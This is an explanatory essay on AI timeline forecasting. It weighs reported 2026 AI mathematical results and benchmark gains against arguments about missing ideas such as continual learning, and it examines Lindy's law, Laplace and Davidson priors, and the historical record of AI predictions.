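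Companies spend heavily on teaching models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which Patel argues would be pointless if the models were about to learn such skills by themselves. This is suggestive but not decisive, since a company might teach common skills in advance because it is cheaper to do so once, as Patel partly concedes. Some people expect an automated AI researcher to solve continual learning, but Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. A reader replied that AI need only speed up ordinary research. If the problem would take people another 5 to 15 years, AI that handled all the coding might cut that to one to three years.

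Patel says what would change his mind. If AI could learn as employees do, he argues, companies would adopt it faster than they hire people and would pay trillions of dollars a year for it. He expected AI companies to announce something called continual learning in 2026, but human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Google's Gemini 3, released in 2025, could automate half of all knowledge work. He thinks it reasonable to keep moving the goalposts, because he has learned from each success that jobs involve more than he had realised.

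### What models did in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it the next day. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of work that needs unpredictable insight.

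Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that a proof needed "something beyond current AI" and might come in 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* adds that he expected it to require a new kind of mathematics.

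Tao had therefore named an ingredient he thought AI lacked and a task he thought required it. Within weeks, a system did the task, either without that ingredient or with a version of it that nobody had noticed. The proof also made a 2025 observation of Demski's out of date. When he asked language models to prove new theorems, their proofs usually contained a basic error, and with newer models the error was only harder to find.

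The proof's bearing on Benson-Tilsen's and Byrnes's claims is less clear, because a human took part and nobody yet understands the argument well. Alpöge says he guided the approach to a promising analogy before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the pair a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Tao said afterwards that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof. Alpöge says it draws together an astounding amount of existing mathematics. It may be an enormous combination of known ideas, which Demski thought a model without originality might manage.

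Other results from the autumn fit that reading less well. In October OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes an algorithm that solves a logic problem faster than a standard assumption allowed. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

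These results nearly meet Benson-Tilsen's second condition, insightful science done alone, at least if mathematics and computer science count. They don't settle the first, which requires many interesting new concepts rather than proofs of statements that people had already written down. The proof also bears on Byrnes's argument, because Alpöge traces the path to it back to a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, about six weeks before he finished. Unless Anthropic retrained the model in between, Claude was working with at least one idea that was not in its training data. One new idea in a subject its training data already covered is much less than the whole of linear algebra, but more than a reader of Byrnes might have expected.

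Models also improved on ARC-AGI-3, which tests them in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Language models can therefore now cope with at least some unfamiliar situations whose rules they have to discover. Scores also depend on the software around the model, so what looks like a missing ability can be a fault in that software. An earlier version of Astra, for example, scored far higher once the test preserved its reasoning between requests.

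Benson-Tilsen could answer that he never accepted this kind of test. When Demski suggested a benchmark like ARC-AGI in 2025, he replied that benchmarks measure the wrong thing because they consist of short, standardised tasks with clear criteria for success. That reply keeps the result from counting against his view, but it also leaves fewer observations that could.

A reader of the dialogue made a claim that was easier to prove wrong. He thought the models' real weakness was agency, the ability to carry out a long task in the world, and noted that Claude had failed to run a vending machine business sensibly. He said he would change his mind if AI could complete realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. METR now reports figures of up to 27 hours for public models, but its tasks have checkable answers and are tidier than most real work.

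### What the results leave standing

Researchers have not solved continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues) still treated it as the next question for the field, and observed that most researchers approach it by managing a model's context rather than by changing the model.

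That approach may accomplish a lot. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memories and longer contexts will make models quite good at carrying lessons forward during 2026 and 2027, without any new algorithm. The essay also describes a typical failure, in which a model keeps bringing up a stored note in irrelevant conversations. If better notes are enough for most jobs, Patel will have correctly identified the gap but overestimated how hard it was to close. If they aren't, the case for Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm gets stronger.

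The results also don't show that AI has good judgement where nobody can check the answer. Mathematics in Lean is the extreme case of checkable work, since a program can tell with near certainty whether a proof is correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws the opposite conclusion in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argues that if a model can do mathematics like this, it was never held back elsewhere by a lack of raw intelligence, but by a lack of context and know-how.

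Wang's conclusion would follow if intelligence were one quantity and the proof had measured it. Patel could accept everything Wang says without changing his forecast, because context and know-how are what he thinks models can't acquire efficiently. Tasks that are hard to grade would provide better evidence, and METR has found models improving on some of those too.

Models also remain unreliable on some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) contains 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Because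 the questions were chosen to be hard for models, a 14-point shortfall doesn't look like proof that some principle remains undiscovered. But if longer reasoning doesn't correct mistakes in perception, the method behind the mathematical results may not correct them either.

Benson-Tilsen's condition about data has also not been met, since none of these results came from a model that learned from roughly as much text as a well-read person. The best evidence that such a model is possible comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that Demski cited. Its entrants trained models on about as much language as a person hears and reads, and these models matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen saw only that they were much worse than current models, but Demski thought the result impressive for such small budgets.

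### Extending a curve from zero

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, distinguished two ways of forecasting what AI will do. One is to measure what it can do now and how fast that is changing, then extrapolate the trend. The other is to estimate how hard a task is from first principles, for instance from the computing power of the human brain and the amount of data available. Erdil argued that the first works better for tasks AI already does at some minimal level, and the second for tasks it can't do at all.

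People have repeatedly been wrong to assume that future AI would be a better version of the AI they had. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules, just as deep learning was making it unnecessary to write them. Later, when the leading systems mostly classified and predicted things, a popular book described AI as cheap prediction, before models that write and draw appeared. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

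ARC-AGI-3 supports Erdil's view. A straight line through scores near zero would have put success decades away, and it took eight months. But AI won't necessarily succeed soon at every task it now fails. A score of zero doesn't show whether success is near or far, because a system gets the same score whether it narrowly fails or is nowhere close.

For such tasks, Erdil starts from the human brain, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. Learning up to the age of 30 therefore takes about 10^24 operations. AI companies already train models with more than that, but they lack the brain's learning algorithm. Evolution found it with at most 10^45 operations, and people had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 on AI. Erdil assumes that each tenfold increase between those figures is equally likely to be the one that produces an algorithm as good. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 tenfold increases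 left, and he expected three of them by 2030, which gives a probability of 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is well above 10% because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The calculation at least allows for an undiscovered algorithm and still gives a substantial chance of an early date. But it assumes that more computing power will lead to the discovery. Benson-Tilsen disputes this in his essay on timelines, arguing that an artificial evolution would itself need new ideas to work, as well as a great many generations run one after another. If he is right, the three steps by 2030 cover much less than a fifth of the way.

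Erdil's approach also explains why a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before a robot that can match an eight-year-old. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and very little time to refine scientific reasoning. AI should therefore catch up with people sooner in science than in housework. If so, the tasks LeCun points to are among the last that AI will master, and failure at them is weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to do research. They still matter for definitions of human-level AI that include physical work.

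### How many ideas remain

When a system succeeds at a task that supposedly required a missing ingredient, either the task didn't require it or the system has acquired it. Benson-Tilsen tends to draw the first conclusion and Demski the second. Under either conclusion, we still don't know how many other ingredients are missing, because we can't infer what unsolved tasks need from a list of solved ones. We can't infer the number from failures either, since driving, on-the-job learning and reliable vision might all depend on the same discovery, on three different ones, or only on more engineering. Commenters on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, add that companies will search harder for new approaches once progress with the present one slows.

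A success can still be evidence about how many ideas are missing, and its strength depends on what someone expected beforehand. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster thought it equally likely that one idea was missing and that five were. If she gave AI a 30% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis that year with one idea missing, and a 10% chance with five, a proof should move her from even odds to three to one in favour of one missing idea. If she gave it 10% in both cases, because she thought proofs needed none of the missing ideas, it shouldn't change her odds. She has to choose those percentages before the proof appears, because someone who decides only afterwards that a task never needed the missing ideas can explain away any success.

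## Estimating the wait for an unknown breakthrough

Suppose human-level AI needs one more idea as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Nobody can describe the idea, but a forecaster can estimate the wait for it from how long people have waited so far. Scott Alexander did this in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who argue that human-level AI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm.

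Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, and asks how new it has to be. He thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models. If so, the missing idea might be about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old. A more pessimistic critic might want one as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. He gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized idea within three years, and the same chance of one the size of deep learning within about five. People who expect language models to be enough often give similar dates for human-level AI.

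### From elapsed time to odds

Alexander gets these figures from Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown cause is expected to last about as long again as it already has. The name comes from a 1964 anecdote about comedians' careers, told at Lindy's delicatessen. By this rule, a book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print for about forty more.

To turn the rule into odds, let *a* be the number of years a wait has lasted and *T* its total length, which nobody knows. If today is a random moment in the wait, the fraction that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait ends within *t* more years if *T* is no more than *a* + *t*. In that case, the fraction that has already passed is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*), and the chance of this is

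1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

For the transformer, *a* is 9, so the chance of an equally important idea within three years is 3/12, or 25%. The chance within nine years is 9/18, or 50%, which makes nine years the median wait. The wait has a 25% chance of lasting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 81. Alexander sometimes calls the median an average, but the average is infinite because such long waits are possible.

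A wait always has a 25% chance of ending within a third of the time it has already lasted. The results therefore depend heavily on which past advance the forecaster counts from. The advances in this table come from Alexander's list, except in the last row, which counts from the conference where AI research is usually said to have begun.

| The wait began with | Years so far | 25% chance of ending within | 50% chance of ending within |
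|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| The Dartmouth conference, 1956 | 70 | 23 years | 70 years |

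The estimated date is very early if we assume that AI needs one more advance like those of 2022 or 2024, and late if we assume that researchers have to start again from the 1960s. Even under the second assumption, there is a one-in-four chance that the new idea comes by about 2046.

### When elapsed time is a good guide

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the random-moment argument in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its existence, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He published the argument in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, which gives a 95% range of 200,000 to 8 million years for the total lifetime of the human species.

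Gott also tested the rule on things that end sooner. In *Space Longevity*, he reports that for 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, the 95% range was right 94.55% of the time, with one case still undecided. But the range is so wide that it is hard for it to be wrong. It runs from one thirty-ninth of the present age to thirty-nine times it, so a leader who has been in office for four years would have between about five weeks and 156 years left.

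*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) shows how badly the rule does when people know more than an age. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves argues that the random-moment argument works only for someone who doesn't know the present age, and that once you know the Wall is eight years old, you should start with what you already believed about how long such walls last and rule out anything under eight years. This gives Gott's formula only if you know of no typical lifespan for that kind of thing.

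Another way to derive the formula doesn't need a random moment. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every possible rate seems equally likely beforehand. After nine years without a breakthrough, high rates are less plausible, because a breakthrough would probably have come by now. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that averaging over the remaining possibilities leads to the same formula in the long run. Similarly, the longer you roll a die with an unknown number of sides without getting a 1, the more sides you should think it has, although the die hasn't changed.

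That is a better justification for using the rule on AI, but it still assumes near-total ignorance of the rate. Ord warns that the rule's estimate can become less accurate than others as people learn more about how long such things last. Forecasters know something about AI research, including how many people work on it and how long comparable projects have taken. Alexander's 25% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate, which forecasters should adjust using other evidence.

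### One breakthrough or several

A simpler method is to assume the rate is known. If breakthroughs as big as the transformer arrive at random, on average once every nine years, the chance of none in the next three years is *e*^(−3/9), or about 72%. That leaves a 28% chance of at least one, close to Alexander's 25%.

If two breakthroughs are needed, one after the other, the chance of getting both within three years is only about 4.5%, compared with 24% for getting exactly one. If the rate is unknown, the chance of getting both is slightly higher, about 6% (25% × 25%), because a quick first breakthrough would suggest a high rate.

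| Breakthroughs needed | Within 3 years, known rate | Within 3 years, unknown rate | Within 10 years, known rate | Within 10 years, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 25% | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6% | 31% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

The probability of an early date depends far more on the number of missing ideas than on the choice between these two rules. Alexander's argument works against someone who says "AI needs a new paradigm, so it is decades away", but it is much weaker against Benson-Tilsen, who thinks several ideas are missing.

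The figures also help to interpret forecasts that depend on several advances. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI still needed continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If those were four separate ideas as big as the transformer, and such ideas arrived one after another at a rate of one every nine years, the chance of getting all four within three years would be about 1 in 2,500. With four independent searches running at once, each with a 28% chance of success in that time, the chance would be 0.6%. To be confident of his date, Hassabis has to believe that most of these advances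 are much smaller than the transformer, that one idea would supply several of them, or that ideas now come much faster.

### Seventy years without success

A forecaster can count the years in which people have tried and failed to build human-level AI, instead of counting breakthroughs. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

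The 70 years from 1956 to 2026 passed without success, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance of ten more years without success is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is about 12%. Lindy's law gives nearly the same figure, 10/80, because it rests on nearly the same assumptions.

The estimate from Laplace's rule is for the wait until human-level AI itself, however many breakthroughs that takes. It looks much more pessimistic than Alexander's estimate, which covers only the wait for one more breakthrough. The two would roughly agree if human-level AI required about three more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

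Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on Laplace's rule. Applied to the 64 years of failure up to 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But applied in 1956, it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Those odds are too optimistic for an ambitious research project, and starting with them makes the later estimates too high as well.

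Davidson replaced the 50% chance for the first year with about 1 in 300, and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was plausible. He chose these figures by comparing AGI with other projects. He listed 11 major achievements of science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years. He also looked at notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, though he thought this comparison the least informative. In his model, each year without success adds one to the denominator, so by the end of 2020 the yearly chance had fallen to 1 in 364. That gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

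The starting date mattered less than one might expect. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability of human-level AI by 2036 was 4.8% if the count began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 2.3% if it began in 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols. Starting in 5000 BC lowered it to 0.2%, but Davidson thought this was misleading because technology barely changed in most of those years. When he gave ancient years less weight, the probability rose to about 3%.

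The definition of a trial mattered more. Davidson's central estimate rose to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial, and to 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Research and computing power had both been growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years up to 2036. His combined estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1–18%, and 20% by 2100.

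A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI or its probability. Davidson's method avoids part of this problem. A forecaster can start from the chance of success in, say, the first twenty years, and then it hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But the forecaster still has to choose that chance, and Davidson thought people could reasonably differ from his choice by a factor of three or more in either direction.

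These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out what AI could do, and warned that this made his near-term figures too high because the AI of the time was nowhere near human level. AI has improved enormously since then, but the yearly version of his model can't take that into account. Its estimate would only have moved from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370 by the end of 2026, because its only new input is six more years of failure.

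Davidson also concluded that seventy years of failure is weak evidence that AGI is far off, and this conclusion has held up better. In his model, those failures lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a drop of less than a fifth. Someone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 could not base this mainly on the failures so far. They had to believe that, even when research began, AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

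### Adjusting the estimate for AI

Alexander chose his list of breakthroughs in hindsight, as steps towards today's language models. Someone else might add backpropagation, the method by which networks with several layers learn, or leave out chatbots. An estimate based on Lindy's law depends only on the date of the latest comparable advance, but one that assumes a fixed rate depends on how many advances are counted. If only deep learning and the transformer are counted as large enough since 1956, the rate is one per 35 years, and the chance of another within three years is 8% rather than 28%.

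The next breakthrough also may not be the one human-level AI needs. The transformer was a major advance, but it didn't give AI the ability to learn on the job. If each new breakthrough has a 50% chance of being the right one, the 28% falls to 15%.

The delay between finding an idea and using it also matters. The transformer took about five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time building larger models and now have the computing power to train a new kind of model at full size almost immediately. That should shorten the delay, but a new method might need different chips, or experience that nobody can gather in a data centre. If putting the idea to use takes two years, human-level AI within three years requires the breakthrough within one, and the chance of that is 10%, not 25%. But people often recognise an important idea only years after its publication,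 so the next one may already be in print.

Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander thinks growing numbers of researchers usually make up for this, so advances keep coming at about the same rate. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI is starting to help them, he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law suggests.

Measuring the wait in work instead of years gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before Davidson wrote. If research effort has grown at that rate since 2017 and continues to, the next three years will contain 38% of all the work done between 2017 and the end of 2029. Lindy's law would then give a 38% chance of a breakthrough in that time, rather than 25%, if ideas are no harder to find than before. If ideas get harder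 to find as fast as effort grows, the chance returns to 25%, and if they get harder faster than that, it is lower. So growing effort gives Alexander a reason to expect a shorter wait, but it doesn't justify his treating Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. Rates based on the past can also rise quickly. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures came from a time when only people were working on them.

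Finally, people don't ask about AI at random moments. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that far more people become interested as the end of the wait approaches. If their number grows exponentially, half of them will be asking during the last doubling before AGI arrives. Lindy's law would then overestimate the remaining wait. But people also get interested in AI just after a breakthrough, when the rule predicts that the next one is very close. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of an equally important idea by 2026. By Alexander's account, none has come. One miss at those odds isn't very surprising, but it shows that the rule is unreliable soon after a breakthrough.

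### How long a trend lasts

Alexander applies the same rule to trends in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. People who doubt that AI will keep improving often point out that exponential growth always levels off eventually. He agrees, but says they still have to explain why it would level off soon. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off much sooner than they did, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about growth in solar power.

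If you know nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander's default is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present period of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. That gives it a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and a 7/17 (41%) chance of lasting at least ten more. By this rule, a forecaster who extends a curve to mid-2028 is relying on a trend with about an 82% chance of lasting that long, but the trend will more likely than not end before 2036.

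Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, so the 22% covers both a slowdown and a speedup. He considers the rule a last resort and would rather predict a trend from its causes. For example, an engineer who understood jet engines could have worked out roughly where the airspeed record would stop. Forecasters understand some of what drives AI progress, such as the cost of data centres, but not why larger models keep getting better or whether they will continue to.

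### If progress stalls

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander also argues that new paradigms have taken over when the old one could no longer turn more computing power into better results. As long as language models keep improving with scale, companies have no reason to risk an alternative. If they stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume at the same rate. If he is right, the missing paradigm would hardly affect the date, and a forecaster could extend the present trend even if language models can't reach human-level AI.

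Something like this may have happened in 2024. Larger models seemed to be bringing smaller gains, and companies soon found that they could make progress by training on problems with checkable answers. But that method built on existing language models, and researchers already had most of what they needed for it. Alexander's claim requires the next idea to also be a proposal companies already have, rather than one nobody has thought of. His list has a gap of 43 years between networks with several layers and modern deep learning. He could answer that for much of that time researchers had the right idea but not enough computing power, which is no longer such an obstacle.

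A stall could also make the search harder to fund. Investors are paying for enormous data centres because they expect AI to keep improving, and they might withdraw before anyone finds a replacement for current methods. Progress also might not visibly stall. If larger models keep getting better at mathematics and programming but still can't learn a job the way a new employee does, companies will have plenty of profitable improvements to make and little pressure to look for a different approach.

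Alexander's two claims are also in tension. He uses the nine years since the transformer to estimate how hard it is to find another idea as important. But if, as he also claims, companies look seriously for a new paradigm only when the old one stops working, they weren't seriously looking for most of those nine years. The wait could then be much shorter than Lindy's law suggests, because a serious search has hardly begun, or much longer, because nobody yet knows how hard the search is. Some researchers, including LeCun, have been looking all along, and their failure to produce a successor so far is mild evidence that it will take more than a few months.

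## The record of past predictions about AI and other inventions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and AI*, which suggested that computers were close to their limits. Both were wrong. By 1985 computers could still do very little of people's work, but they have kept improving in the six decades since Dreyfus wrote.

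*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) considers how Dreyfus's paper and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference would have seemed to readers at the time. The conference organisers included the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They split the problem carefully into parts and hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Dreyfus had no background in computing, so a sensible reader would have trusted the organisers over him.

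But the organisers were badly wrong, and Dreyfus was right about a good deal. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess programs were a long way off, and he saw how much trouble the ambiguity of ordinary language would cause. He went too far when he claimed that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent digital machines. Researchers later found methods that got around the obstacles he described. A critic can be right about what current methods can't do, as LeCun and Marcus may be today, and still misjudge how long the obstacles will last.

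### Ninety-five dates

Single bad predictions are easy to find, so a large collection is better evidence. For their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had built by searching the literature since 1950. It held 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. This makes the predictions comparable, but it can distort them. The midpoint rule places "within 100 years" fifty years earlier than "in about 100 years", though people who use these phrases probably don't mean dates that far apart.

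The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is near enough to attract interest but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction before the forecaster retires. Another cynical theory, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found only 12 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

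Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning that someone had given a date on an expert's say-so without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a list of experts, and they agreed that it was an error. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had ended up in both the expert and non-expert groups.

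Armstrong then redid the comparison with proper groups. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is an edited version of the same data that omits duplicates, surveys and some biased entries and adds a few missing predictions. It contains 65 predictions. The first two columns of figures below come from Armstrong's new comparison and the last from the edited data.

| Who made the prediction | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
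|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ a lot, but some are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" in the last column. AGI researchers may give earlier dates partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The differences therefore don't show that AGI researchers know more.

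Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed were made about as many years ahead as the rest. They inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Three of the six are ten-year predictions and only one is a thirty-year prediction, although people made equal numbers of each. Failed predictions tend to be short-range because those reach their dates sooner. So if the failed predictions were made about as many years ahead as the rest, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

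In the edited data, people making predictions before and after 2000 expected human-level AI to be a similar number of years away. They might have been ignoring changes in the field, but as with the 20-sided die, a date that keeps receding isn't always a sign of bad reasoning.

It is also too early to call most of the "twenty years away" predictions failures. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2026 and 2035. The median date in the database, as Armstrong coded it, is 2030. If human-level AI arrives around then, many of these people will have been right, whether or not they had good reasons.

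### Who publishes a date

A collection of published predictions can't show what most researchers believed, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably leave it out. Someone who searches the books for predictions will find only the early ones.

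The way people record predictions can add to the problem. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction, but not Kapor's.

To estimate how far public statements are biased toward early dates, AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people, who had answered because someone asked them. The surveys gave later dates, typically by less than a decade. This comparison doesn't capture the optimism of people who choose to work on AI, because that optimism affects surveys too. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts that second bias at "roughly decades", based largely on the gap between the dates predicted by AGI researchers and by other AI researchers.

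The field's reputation for early overconfidence may come partly from who spoke in public. The edited database has six predictions from before 1980, and all six put AI closer than the whole collection's median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. But in 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey of 63 researchers, and MIRI notes that their most common answer for human-level AI was "more than 50 years". By most definitions, they were right. The survey offered few options, with none between 20 and 50 years, so it doesn't show that they could have picked the right decade.

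### Atoms and aeroplanes

People who argue about when human-level AI will arrive also tell stories about other inventions. In one favourite, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms in a speech on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. People usually tell this story to show that even the leading expert can call something impossible just before it happens.

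Accounts of the speech differ. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), Rutherford said that experiments had proved such hopes to be "moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he spoke only of present means and "our present knowledge". According to a 1939 biography, he added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

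Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, defends Rutherford on the grounds that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons. Very few of the protons hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method, but if he also said "unlikely ever", he made the same mistake as Dreyfus.

Szilard's idea was also less complete than it sounds in the story. A chain reaction needs an element that releases more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbs, and Szilard didn't know of one. The patent he first applied for in 1934 describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor, according to a historian's analysis on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Its examples use beryllium and carbon, and depend on heavy versions of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist. He was missing nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. Szilard was unusually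 quick to see what it meant because he had already worked through much of the rest.

The first reactor, in December 1942, came nine years after the speech and needed a discovery that neither man foresaw. That is still very soon for something the leading expert had dismissed. Szilard had the right general plan for five years before anyone could use it.

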